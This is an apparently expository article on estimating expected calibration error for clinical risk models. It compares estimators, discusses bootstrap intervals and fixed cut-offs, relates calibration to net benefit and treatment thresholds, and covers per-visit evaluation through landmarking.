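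Smooth ECE starts from each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk. It smooths the residuals along the scale of predicted risk and measures the area between the resulting curve and zero. The method chooses the bandwidth that equals the resulting smooth ECE. For example, if smooth ECE is 0.03, the smoothing kernel has a standard deviation of 0.03. The analyst does not have to choose a bandwidth, but chance errors again do not cancel, because the area uses the curve's absolute value.

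### Estimating only the direction of the error

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can estimate absolute ECE knowing only whether each predicted risk is too high or too low, without knowing the exact event rate at that risk.

The analyst divides the patients at random into five groups and uses four of them to fit a recalibration function, which turns each predicted risk into a corrected one. For each patient in the fifth group, the analyst checks only whether the corrected risk is higher or lower than the original. The patient's contribution is the outcome minus the predicted risk if the corrected risk is higher, and the predicted risk minus the outcome if it is lower. The analyst repeats this with each of the other groups held out, then averages all the contributions.

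Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 20%, the event rate among such patients is 28%, and the corrected risk is 30%. The patient contributes 0.8 with the event and −0.2 without it. The average contribution is 0.28 × 0.8 − 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.08, which equals the true gap between the event rate and the predicted risk. The corrected risk is two percentage points too high, but this doesn't affect the result because it is still on the correct side of the predicted risk. If the corrected risk were 15%, it would be on the wrong side, and the average contribution would be −0.08.

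Getting the direction wrong lowers the estimate. Chance cannot raise the estimate above the true ECE on average, because the function was fitted without the outcomes of the patients it is tested on. For a perfectly calibrated model, contributions average zero whichever direction the function picks. Replacing a negative final result with 0, as Berta and colleagues do, brings back a little upward bias. Mistakes about direction are most likely where the gap is small, which is also where they lower the estimate least.

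### Comparing neighbouring patients

Chatterjee and Barber's method, rankECE, needs neither bins nor a recalibration function. The analyst sorts the patients by predicted risk, calculates each one's residual, multiplies it by the next patient's residual, and divides the sum of the products by the number of patients:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Neighbours in this list have almost the same predicted risk, but their outcomes are independent. If their predicted risks are correct, each residual averages zero, and so does the product of the two. If both have a predicted risk of 20% and a true risk of 30%, each residual averages 0.1 and the product averages 0.01, the square of the gap. rankECE therefore estimates squared ECE, as the debiased estimator does.

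Chatterjee and Barber prove that the estimator's average never exceeds the true squared ECE and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of patients. V is the total amount by which the gap between predicted and actual risk rises and falls as predicted risk goes from 0 to 1. If V is 0.4 and there are 1,000 patients, the shortfall is at most 0.0014. This is small compared with 0.01, the square of a ten-percentage-point gap, but larger than 0.0009, the square of a three-point gap.

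The method does best when the calibration curve is irregular. In one of the paper's examples, the true event rate alternates between 20 percentage points above and below the prediction for 25 full cycles, so the true squared ECE is 0.04. A five-bin estimate would be at most 0.008 even with unlimited data, while rankECE would average at least 0.038 with 10,000 cases. A clinical model is unlikely to have a calibration curve this irregular.

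The weakness of rankECE is that single pairs of patients are noisy. For a perfectly calibrated model and 1,000 patients with risks near 10%, Chatterjee and Barber's theory gives rankECE a standard deviation of 0.0028, which is the square of a gap of about five percentage points. The debiased estimator with ten equal-count bins would have a standard deviation of about 0.0004, because each bin pools 100 patients. In a study of that size, the debiased estimator is probably the better choice unless there is reason to expect an irregular curve.

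### How accurate the estimators are

Testing an estimator requires knowing the true calibration error, which is unknown for real data. Berta and colleagues therefore simulated outcomes for 176 classifiers, eight for each of 22 datasets. Most of the datasets are not medical (they include bank marketing and phishing websites). For each classifier, they used a separate model to learn a realistic relationship between predictions and event rates, treated that relationship as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it three times. The median true ECE was 0.012, so most classifiers were already well calibrated.

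| Estimator of absolute ECE | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Estimates above the truth | Total error, relative to total true ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default version | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |
| V-ECE with a three-parameter curve | 0.84 | 24% | 22% |
| 15 equal-count bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% |
| KDE-ECE | 2.20 | 97% | 88% |

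The standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins was typically a third too high, and V-ECE about a sixth too low. The default version of V-ECE corrects the predictions with an ensemble of decision trees and takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases. The version that uses a three-parameter curve instead was slightly more accurate and takes about three milliseconds.

For squared ECE, the debiased estimator had a median ratio of 0.97, compared with 0.48 for V-ECE. The paper's text describes V-ECE as better on this measure, but its detailed results show a statistical tie, with a total error of 25% for both.

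An estimator with a large bias can still put models in the right order. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models for each dataset, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.79 for 15 equal-width bins and 0.66 for V-ECE. If all the models are tested on the same cases, much of the upward bias is shared and does not affect their order. This does not apply to ECE values from studies of different sizes.

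Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on four language models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative. They drew 100 samples at each size, from 100 to 10,000 reviews, and compared the results with a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews. RankECE was closer to this reference than the binned estimates. Using ten bins worked well for two of the models but not for the other two, and using 20 reviews per bin gave estimates that were persistently too high.

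### What no estimator can guarantee

No method can estimate ECE accurately for every possible population. Chatterjee and Barber make this precise for squared ECE. If a model's predictions cover a continuous range around some value c, then every estimator has a worst-case bias of at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.125 at c = 0.5. This bound does not depend on the number of patients, so a larger study does not remove the problem.

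When predictions are continuous, almost no two patients have exactly the same one. A model could predict close to 50% for every patient while each patient is either certain to have the event or certain not to, with the two kinds alternating extremely finely along the scale of predicted risk. About half the patients would have the event, just as if the model were perfect, but the true ECE would be close to 0.5. Ruling this out requires assuming that the event rate changes smoothly with predicted risk. Kumar and colleagues point out that data cannot verify such an assumption. The assumption is usually reasonable in medicine, since patients with a predicted risk of 20.1% should not differ sharply from patients at 20.2%.

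For any one model and population, rankECE still approaches the true squared ECE as the number of patients grows, but no number of patients is guaranteed to be enough for every population.

It is also impossible to build an estimator that is right on average, even in a very simple case. Berta and colleagues consider a model that predicts 50% for everyone. If the true event rate is θ, the ECE is |θ − 0.5|. The average result of any estimator based on n outcomes is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth, but |θ − 0.5| has a sharp corner at 0.5, so the two can't be equal for every θ.

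### Why bootstrap intervals can mislead

A confidence interval is meant to show how uncertain an ECE is. A common method is the percentile bootstrap, which Van Calster and colleagues used when validating the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. They resampled their 894 women with replacement 1,000 times, recalculated each performance measure in every sample, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

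Resampling counts chance error in ECE twice. The original sample already contains gaps due to chance, and each new sample reproduces them as if they were real and adds more. In a perfectly calibrated bin, this roughly doubles the variance of the gap, so the average absolute gap grows by a factor of about 1.4 (√2).

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with risks near 10%, split into ten bins, suppose again that the model is perfectly calibrated. The true ECE is 0, the study's estimate averages 0.024, and the bootstrap values average about 0.034. Virtually every bootstrap value is above zero, so the bootstrap interval excludes the true ECE. With 50 bins, the estimate would average about 0.05 and a typical interval would run from roughly 0.06 to 0.09, excluding even the estimate itself.

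Comparing the ECE with what a perfectly calibrated model would have scored is more informative. The analyst keeps the patients' predicted risks, simulates new outcomes as if every risk were correct, and calculates ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of values that chance alone would produce. For ADNEX, ten equal groups would hold about 89 women each. The floor for one group, meaning the average gap expected from chance alone, is 0.018 if the true risk is 5% and 0.042 if it is 50%, so an ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 in that study would not be evidence of miscalibration. It would not prove good calibration either, because real errors can go undetected in a small study.

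Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations that a validation study include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, and say that comparing the calibration of several models often requires more. If 10% of patients have the event, 100 events requires 1,000 patients. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an average measured error of 0.024 in a sample of that size.

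### Fixed cut-offs

Some studies judge ECE against a fixed limit. In *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, Volpi e Silva, Nogueira-Pileggi and colleagues (2026) treated values below 0.05 as a sign of high calibration accuracy for a model that uses Brazilian outpatient records to identify people at risk of heart failure.

A perfectly calibrated model can fail an ECE limit of 0.05. If 250 patients have risks near 30% and the analyst divides them into ten bins of 25, chance alone gives an average ECE of about 0.073.

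A useless model can meet the same ECE limit when the event is rare. If 1% of patients have the event and a model predicts zero risk for everyone, its ECE is 0.01. If 4% had the event, its ECE would be 0.04, still within the limit. Dividing ECE by the event rate reveals the problem because a model that always predicts zero then scores 1, however rare the event is.

Passing in one population may also be weak evidence of good calibration in another. Volpi e Silva and colleagues trained their model on about 20,000 people, half of whom had heart failure. ECE was 0.03 in this group and 0.01 to 0.02 in two validation groups, well within the limit. They then applied the model, without recalibration, to 8,716 people, of whom 175 (2%) had heart failure, a proportion closer to the real one. They described the calibration there as acceptable, but the Brier score was 0.189, much higher (worse) than the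 0.020 that would result from predicting 2% for everyone.

That Brier score is enough to show that the model's ECE would have exceeded the 0.05 limit in this group. The 2% of people with heart failure can contribute at most 0.020 to the score, so those without it contribute at least 0.169. For people without heart failure, the squared error is the square of the predicted risk. A risk is never smaller than its own square, so the average predicted risk in the whole group must be at least 16.9%. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between the average predicted risk and the 2% event rate, so it was at least 0.149 with any choice of bins, about three times the limit.

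## What calibration error means for treatment decisions

ECE weights every percentage point of error equally, wherever it occurs on the risk scale. Most treatment decisions are yes or no, with the clinician intervening if the predicted risk is at or above a threshold. An error then changes a patient's treatment only if the predicted and true risks fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so whether a given ECE matters depends on where the threshold lies.

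### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that treating a patient who has a disease brings a benefit B, compared with leaving her untreated, and that treating a patient who does not have it does harm H. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the threshold t:

t × B = (1 − t) × H, or t / (1 − t) = H / B

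Above t, treatment does more good than harm on average, and below t it does more harm than good.

Van Calster and colleagues apply this to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, where the choice is between advanced surgery for cancer and a more conservative operation. The commonly recommended threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. A surgeon who uses this threshold judges that advanced surgery helps a woman with cancer nine times as much as it harms a woman with a benign tumour, and so accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same decision.

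| Threshold | Harm of unnecessary surgery : benefit of necessary surgery | Unnecessary operations accepted per necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 : 19 | 19 |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | 9 |
| 20% | 1 : 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 : 3 | 1.5 |

This ratio is a medical judgement and cannot be calculated from validation data. Some researchers instead choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag. Van Calster and colleagues object that this method treats the two as equally important and implicitly sets the threshold at the event rate. In the ADNEX data 49% of the women had cancer, so using the index implies that an unnecessary operation is about as bad as a missed cancer.

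### Net benefit

Net benefit applies the same ratio to a whole group of patients. It is the share of true positives (treated patients who have the event) minus the share of false positives (treated patients who do not), with false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

At a 10% threshold, nine false positives offset one true positive. A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to treating five patients with the event per 100 patients, and no one without it. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and treating everyone has a net benefit of (event rate − t)/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. A model is useful at a threshold only if it has a higher net benefit than both. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds.

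An equivalent formula in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* makes the role of calibration clearer:

Net benefit = s × (o − t)/(1 − t)

Here s is the share of patients with a predicted risk of at least t, and o is the event rate among them. The model beats treating no one exactly when o is above t, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the remaining patients is below t.

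A model with inaccurate predicted risks can still be no worse for treatment decisions than treating everyone or treating no one. In one of the paper's examples, half the patients have a predicted risk of 80% and a true risk of 90%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 20% and a true risk of 10%. The ECE is 0.10, but the model is no worse than either strategy at any threshold. Moderate calibration guarantees this on average, but it isn't necessary.

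### Two models with the same ECE

Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have a true risk of 0.06 and the other half have a true risk of 0.50. Model A predicts 0.06 for the first group and 0.60 for the second. Model B predicts 0.16 for the first group and 0.50 for the second. Each model is off by 0.10 for half the patients, so both have an ECE of 0.05. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, using Model A leads them to treat only the 500 higher-risk patients, while using Model B leads them to treat all 1,000.

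| | Prediction for true risk 0.06 | Prediction for true risk 0.50 | Patients treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.06 | 0.60 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0.222 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 280 | 720 | 0.200 |

For model A, net benefit is 0.250 − 0.250/9 = 0.222. Doctors who follow model B treat everyone, so its net benefit is the same as for treating everyone, 0.280 − 0.720/9 = 0.200. They treat 500 more patients than doctors who follow model A, and only 30 of those patients have the event. The other 470 are false positives, and their harm equals the benefit of about 52 true positives, so the extra treatment does more harm than good.

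Model A's error does not reduce net benefit at this threshold, because a patient needs treatment whether their risk is 50% or 60%. Even a model that predicted 0.01 and 0.95, with an ECE of 0.25, would have a net benefit of 0.222.

At a threshold of 55%, the ranking of the two models reverses. Doctors who follow model A would treat the 500 patients whose true risk is only 50%, for a net benefit of −0.056. Doctors who follow model B would correctly treat no one.

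An error can also matter more at one visit than at another. Suppose Maria's doctors would refer her to palliative care if her one-year risk were 30% or higher. An error of six percentage points could change the decision in April, when her predicted risk was 35%, but not in January (20%) or July (15%).

### ADNEX before and after recalibration

The same pattern can occur in real data. ADNEX underestimated risk in the 894 women of its validation study, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it with a logistic regression fitted to those women's data. This changed the women's predicted risks but not their ranking by risk. The post-recalibration counts in this table are calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

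| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Women at or above the 10% threshold | 578 | 696 |
| … with cancer | 414 | 427 |
| … with a benign tumour | 164 | 269 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by about four fifths, while net benefit barely changed. However, the bootstrap interval for the new ECE, 0.019 to 0.050, does not contain the new estimate.

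Most of the correction applied to women whose treatment it could not change. For example, it raised a predicted risk of 50% to about 70%, which removes a large gap from ECE but leaves the woman far above the threshold. The correction changed the decision only for the 118 women whose original predictions were between roughly 4% and 10%. Of these, 13 (11%) had cancer, a rate so close to the threshold that the benefit and harm of advanced surgery almost cancel out. The harm of the 105 unnecessary operations offsets the benefit of about 11.7 of the 13 necessary ones, leaving a net gain of about 1.3 true positives among 894 women, or 0.0015 per woman.

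ADNEX was already useful before recalibration. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The original model's net benefit was 0.014 higher, and recalibration added about a tenth of that difference.

Accuracy fell by ten percentage points because it gives a false positive the same weight as a missed cancer. Recalibration would look like a mistake if judged by accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using accuracy and similar summary measures for this reason.

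Miscalibration can be harmful even though the change in net benefit was small here. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100, as in the earlier example, would reduce net benefit to 0.

### Overestimation and underestimation

ECE averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed risk, so it can give the same value to errors with opposite consequences. Suppose every patient has a true risk of 8% and a predicted risk of 12%, which gives an ECE of 0.04. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, they treat everyone, and net benefit is 0.080 − 0.920/9 = −0.022, which is worse than treating no one. If the true risk is instead 12% and the predicted risk 8%, ECE is still 0.04, but doctors treat no one and forgo the net benefit of 0.022 from treating everyone.

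A model that overestimates risk is most likely to be worse than treating no one when the treatment threshold is above the event rate, while a model that underestimates risk is most likely to be worse than treating everyone when the threshold is below the event rate.

The direction of calibration error also matters when patients use a prediction to make their own decisions. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that predicts the chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation. A large overestimate would give couples false hope in an already stressful situation, even if the model ranked them well by their chances.

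Even researchers who report signed measures can get the direction of calibration error wrong. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* (Pazaras, Siargkas and colleagues, 2026) describes models developed to predict diabetes in pregnancy, using data on 797 women in Thessaloniki, 14.7% of whom developed it. The best model had an AUROC of 0.664 and an ECE of 0.341 when tested on 160 of the women, including 23 with diabetes (14.4%). The paper repeatedly states that this model underestimated risk, but its results show that the model overestimated it.

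In a bin where predictions are too low, the gap is the event rate minus the mean predicted risk. Predicted risk cannot be below 0, so the gap cannot exceed the bin's event rate. Together, these bins can add at most 0.144, the overall event rate, to the ECE. For an ECE of 0.341, bins where predictions are too high must therefore contribute at least 0.197.

The calibration intercept was −1.83, which is also a sign of overestimation. Based on the reported sensitivity and specificity, 87 of the 160 women had a predicted risk of at least 44.9%, but only 18 of them (21%) developed diabetes. Even if the other 73 women had a predicted risk of zero, the average predicted risk across all 160 would be at least 24%.

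The 44.9% cut-off is itself a warning sign of poor calibration. Pazaras and colleagues chose it with the Youden index, which in a well-calibrated model would give a cut-off near the event rate of about 15%.

The decision curve also points to overestimation. The model had a higher net benefit than either treating everyone or treating no one only at thresholds between about 12.5% and 14.5%, and above 15% its net benefit was negative. If all the predicted risks were too low, the women with predicted risks above any threshold would have an event rate higher than that threshold, and net benefit would be positive.

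Pazaras and colleagues rightly warn against using the predicted risks before recalibration. But if a clinic raised the risks, as the stated direction implies, it would flag even more women who do not need early treatment.

### The STRATOS guidance

The 2024 paper on ADNEX is guidance from STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods for observational studies. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, in December 2025. The guidance assesses 32 performance measures against two criteria.

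One criterion is that a measure should be proper, meaning that no incorrect model can score better on average than the true risks. The other is that it should assess either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions, and if it assesses decisions, it should weigh false positives and false negatives by their consequences. ECE is one of 17 measures that meet both criteria. But being proper is a limited reason to use ECE, because a model that predicts the event rate for everyone also has an ideal ECE of 0.

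The guidance lists four things as essential to report:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event

Van Calster and colleagues describe ECE, the ICI and the estimated calibration index as "not inadvisable, but not essential either", because these measures do not show the nature and direction of miscalibration. They prefer a smoothed calibration plot with confidence intervals. They add that good discrimination and calibration alone do not show that a model can guide surgery, since neither accounts for the consequences of errors.

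### The case for a single number

Calculating net benefit requires a threshold, but developers may not know which thresholds clinicians will use or even which decisions the model will inform. The best argument for ECE is that a single ECE value gives an upper limit on the possible loss for all of these decisions.

For a single threshold t, the reasoning is short. Consider the patients with a predicted risk of p, and let q be their event rate. If p and q are on the same side of t, the error does not change the decision. If they are on opposite sides, each of these patients costs |q − t|/(1 − t) in net benefit. Because t lies between p and q, that is at most |q − p|/(1 − t). Averaging over all patients gives

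lost net benefit ≤ ECE / (1 − t)

The loss is measured against a perfectly recalibrated version of the same model. With an ECE of 0.05 and a threshold of 10%, it is at most 0.056. The loss is 0.022 for model B and zero for model A.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey of calibration theory, gives a more general version that covers every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, including decisions with more than two options. If a model is perfectly calibrated, a decision maker who treats its predictions as true probabilities cannot do better by using them in any other way. If the model is miscalibrated, the loss from treating its predictions as true probabilities is at least the square of ECE and at most twice ECE in the worst such decision.

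For an ECE of 0.05, the worst loss is therefore between 0.0025 and 0.10, a 40-fold range. Both ends are realistic enough to picture:

- If every patient has a predicted risk of 50% and a true risk of 55%, a threshold just above 50% puts every patient on the wrong side, and the loss can reach 0.10.
- If predictions are spread evenly from 5% to 100% and each is five percentage points too high, any one threshold affects only about one patient in 20, and the loss is at most about 0.0026.

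A low ECE therefore limits how much net benefit can be lost to miscalibration, whatever the decision, but the limit is often too loose to be informative. For ADNEX before recalibration, an ECE of 0.091 allows a loss of up to 0.10 at the 10% threshold, whereas recalibration improved net benefit by only 0.0015. If only 3% of patients have the event, no model can have a net benefit above 0.03, so a limit of 0.056 on the loss does not exclude losing all of it.

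A model with a high ECE can still lead to good decisions. The survey describes a population in which half the cases never have the event and half always do. If a model predicts 49.9% for the first half and 50.1% for the second, its ECE is 0.499, but every decision made with a 50% threshold is correct.

Squared calibration error is more closely linked to decisions. An error changes the decision only at thresholds between p and q. If the loss from a wrong decision is |q − t|, the average loss over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100% is (p − q)²/2. This is an instance of a 1989 result by Mark Schervish, which Chatterjee and Barber cite. He showed that every proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, is a mixture of decision losses at different thresholds. But the even spread includes thresholds nobody would use. For ovarian surgery, 60% of the thresholds would be above 40%, the highest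 that clinicians considered reasonable.

### Estimating the guarantee

The limits on lost benefit apply to the ideal ECE. A binned estimate may be far lower, so dividing it by 1 − t does not give a guaranteed limit.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that every calibration measure has this problem. None can both limit the loss for everyone who acts on the exact predictions and approach 0 as the sample from a perfectly calibrated model grows. When predictions are continuous, each patient in a sample has a different one, so a rule chosen in hindsight can assign every patient in the sample the right treatment. Compared with that rule, even a perfectly calibrated model appears to incur a loss. In the paper's example, where predictions are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, this apparent loss is at least one ninth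 at any sample size.

One solution is to change how people use the predictions. The user rounds each predicted risk down to a multiple of 1/m, where m is roughly the cube root of the number of patients in the validation study, and acts on the rounded risk. The loss is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded predictions. For a perfectly calibrated model, the estimate of this limit shrinks towards 0 in proportion to 1/m as the study grows.

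With 1,000 patients, m is 10, and Maria's 35% in April becomes 30%. Rounding doesn't change any decision at a threshold of 10%, because 10% is one of the multiples. At a threshold of 5% it could do harm, because a predicted risk of 8% would round down to 0 and the patient would miss treatment. Bairaktari and colleagues also propose a new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, which gives the same kind of guarantee with a smaller estimation error.

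Chatterjee and Barber take a different approach with rankECE, their measure based on neighbouring patients. They restrict how someone might transform the predictions before acting on them, and show that when rankECE is small, no allowed transformation would improve decisions much. This guarantee is weaker because a transformation outside the allowed class might still help.

### Optimising net benefit directly

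In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) fit a model that gives each characteristic a whole number of points. They choose the points to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits at several preset thresholds, with a penalty for using more characteristics. They argue that a well-calibrated model can still lead to poor decisions if its estimates are imprecise near the threshold.

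Net benefit alone doesn't determine the risk that such a model should display. If 10% and 20% are consecutive preset thresholds, a patient whose score falls between them could see a risk of 11% or 19%, and net benefit would be the same. Chi and Birbil therefore add a step that makes the displayed risks moderately calibrated on the training data. They prove that this step can be done without reducing the area under the net benefit curve at the preset thresholds.

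Better calibration and higher net benefit are compatible goals. For example, if patients with predictions between 10% and 20% have an event rate of 8%, moving their predictions below 10% corrects the calibration and raises net benefit at the 10% threshold. However, the proof covers only the training data, and the main illustration uses the method to predict missed payments by 150,000 borrowers, so the method's value for patients has yet to be shown.

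Net benefit also applies to fewer predictions than calibration does. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, treats ECE and net benefit as separate checks and limits net benefit to predictions linked to a clearly specified action, such as testing, treatment, screening or triage. If Maria only wants to know her prognosis, there is no threshold, and the accuracy of her predicted risk matters instead.

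### What clinicians do with a displayed risk

Net benefit calculations assume that clinicians treat every patient at or above the threshold and no one below it, but in practice they may give a displayed risk more or less weight. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws on an interview study by Tonekaboni and colleagues, in which clinicians saw a certainty score as a kind of explanation that complements the prediction. One junior clinician said a number would count for less in a decision if its exact meaning was unclear.

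Bakumenko and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot set suitable thresholds for action if predicted risks are systematically too high or too low. A doctor who learns that a predicted risk of 20% usually means an actual risk of 10% might compensate by waiting for a higher prediction before treating. If the model is then recalibrated without her knowledge, she could undertreat patients.

The interviews are evidence of what clinicians want from a model, but they don't measure how often a displayed risk changes a decision or whether the change helps the patient. Measuring this would require comparing decisions and patient outcomes between clinicians who see the risk and those who don't.

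## Calculating calibration error at each visit

A clinician acts on the risk a model predicts at a particular visit, and an ECE calculated from all of the model's predictions may not reflect its calibration at that visit. To calculate ECE for each visit, an analyst has to decide which patients belong to the visit, which events count, and how to handle patients whose outcomes are unknown.

### Three kinds of time

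Every prediction has a visit number, a prediction horizon and a calendar date. Maria's second prediction was made at visit 2, in April, with a horizon of one year. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* uses t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on for the visit times, which need not be evenly spaced, and w for the horizon. The prediction made at tₖ covers the period up to tₖ + w.

A model's one-year and five-year risks at the same visit are separate predictions, and each needs its own ECE. *Dynamic Prediction of an Event Using Multiple Longitudinal Markers* treats measures of accuracy as functions of both the time of prediction and the horizon. In *Dynamically predicting renal failure after development of diabetes across biobanks*, Jensen, Dhaubhadel and colleagues (2026) evaluated a kidney failure model at one, five and ten years after a diabetes diagnosis, using horizons of one,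 five and ten years at each of these times.

The effect of visit number on ECE can be confused with the effect of calendar date. If every patient enrolled in 2020 and returned once a year, visit 4 always fell in 2023. A higher ECE at visit 4 could come from the longer follow-up or from something that changed at the hospital in 2023, and the analyst could not tell which. If patients enrolled in different years, the analyst can compare visit 1 and visit 4 within the same calendar year.

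### Landmarking

The usual way to build a dataset for each visit is landmarking, which *Gone with the Record* (2022) traces back to 1983. For each visit, the analyst

1. selects the patients who are still under observation and have not had the event,
2. obtains a predicted risk for each of them from what was known by that visit, and
3. restarts the clock at the visit and records whether the event occurs within the horizon.

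In *Predicting the risk of a clinical event using longitudinal data*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) arrange such data with one row per visit, so Maria has three rows. Each row holds the patient's predictors at that visit and the time from the visit to the event or the end of follow-up.

Information from after the visit must not enter the prediction. It is easy to include by mistake when a variable changes only once. In *Prognostic Modeling Integrating RAS and SMAD4 Status*, Nasca, Tinè and colleagues (2026) predicted survival in metastatic bowel cancer at diagnosis and every three months after that, up to 30 months. About a third of the patients had surgery to remove metastases. The researchers coded surgery as "no" until the date of the operation and "yes" afterwards. If they had coded it as "yes" from the start for those patients, the predictions at diagnosis would have used the fact that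 a patient lived long enough to have the operation.

Patients' histories also differ in length. *MultiSigBERT* (2026), which describes a cancer survival model, summarises a fixed period before each landmark time and adds an indicator for patients whose records do not go back that far. An analyst can use such an indicator to check whether the model is worse calibrated for these patients.

Landmarking is also a way to fit models. *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (2013) fits a new Cox model, a standard regression for the time to an event, to the patients still at risk at each landmark time. *Landmarking with Latent Class Mixed Models for Dynamic Prediction of Time-to-event Data* (2026) compares ways of summarising a patient's earlier measurements for such models, from carrying the last value forward to estimating a whole trajectory. Evaluation by landmarking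 needs only the predicted risks and the outcomes, so it works equally well for models fitted in other ways, such as a neural network or an equation developed on first visits alone.

### Per-visit, pooled and worst-visit ECE

ECE at visit v, or ECEᵥ, is the ordinary binned ECE calculated only from the nᵥ patients in that visit's dataset.

There are three obvious ways to summarize calibration error across several visits in a single number. Pooled ECE is the ECE of the rows from all visits, binned together. The patient-weighted mean is the average of the ECEᵥ values, weighted by nᵥ. The worst-visit ECE is the largest ECEᵥ.

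Pooling can hide a large error. Suppose 500 patients at visit 1 and 500 at visit 4 all have a predicted risk of 0.20.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 4 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Events | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Event rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The model underestimates risk at visit 1 and overestimates it at visit 4. These errors cancel in the pooled bin, so the predictions are moderately calibrated when pooled but not at individual visits. With a treatment threshold of 25%, doctors who follow the model would treat nobody, even though patients at visit 1 have a 30% risk.

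If every visit uses the same bin boundaries, pooled ECE is never higher than the patient-weighted mean, which is never higher than the worst-visit ECE. Pooling adds the signed gaps from different visits before taking the absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. This ordering may fail if the analyst forms equal-count bins separately at each visit, because the pooled bins then have different boundaries.

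The patient-weighted mean prevents errors at different visits from canceling out, but it can still hide poor calibration at a visit with few patients. Suppose ECE is 0.02 for 1,000 patients at visit 1, 0.03 for 600 at visit 2 and 0.12 for 200 at visit 3. The weighted mean is 0.034, which looks acceptable, but the worst-visit ECE is 0.12.

The worst-visit ECE tends to be too high because of chance error, which is often largest at the visit with the fewest patients. Even when visits are the same size, taking the largest of several noisy values raises the result. If a model were perfectly calibrated for four separate groups of 200 patients with risks near 10%, ECE with ten bins would average about 0.05 in each group, but the highest of the four would average about 0.07.

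Chance can also create a difference between pooled ECE and the weighted mean. Suppose 250 different patients attend each of four visits, all with risks near 10%. With ten equal-count bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an average pooled ECE of 0.024, but the weighted mean is about 0.048 because each bin at each visit holds only 25 patients. A gap alone therefore does not show that pooling has hidden an error.

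None of these summaries is an established standard. In *Software Application Profile*, Fries, Choi and colleagues (2023) present a package for landmark models that draws a separate calibration plot for each landmark time. They leave a performance measure that summarises all landmark times to future work. Reporting every ECEᵥ with its number of patients avoids having to choose a summary.

### When fewer patients remain

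Later visits usually have fewer patients, and this alone can make a model appear to get worse. Suppose all true risks are close to 10%, the model predicts them correctly, and the number of patients falls from 1,000 at visit 1 to 200 at visit 4. With ten equal-count bins, each bin holds 100 patients at visit 1 and 20 at visit 4. The average ECE that chance alone produces (the floor) rises from 0.024 to 0.054, so a graph of ECE by visit would show the error more than doubling even though the predicted risks are correct at every visit.

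The simplest remedy is to compare equal numbers of patients. The analyst randomly draws 200 of the 1,000 patients at visit 1, calculates ECE, repeats this many times and compares the average with the result at visit 4. In the example, both would be about 0.054. This discards much of the precision at visit 1, and it equalises the floor only if the risks are also similar. If the patients at visit 4 had risks near 30%, their floor would be 0.082. With the original risks, using two bins of 100 patients at visit 4 would lower the floor to the visit 1 value of 0.024, but more errors could then cancel within each bin.

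Simulating the floor separately at each visit, with outcomes drawn as if every predicted risk were correct, accounts for both the number of patients and their risks. In the example, 95% of the simulated values would lie below about 0.033 at visit 1 and below about 0.074 at visit 4. An observed ECE of 0.05 would therefore be strong evidence of miscalibration at visit 1 but within the range expected by chance at visit 4. Subtracting the floor from the observed ECE overcorrects when the true gaps are large, because chance then adds much less to ECE.

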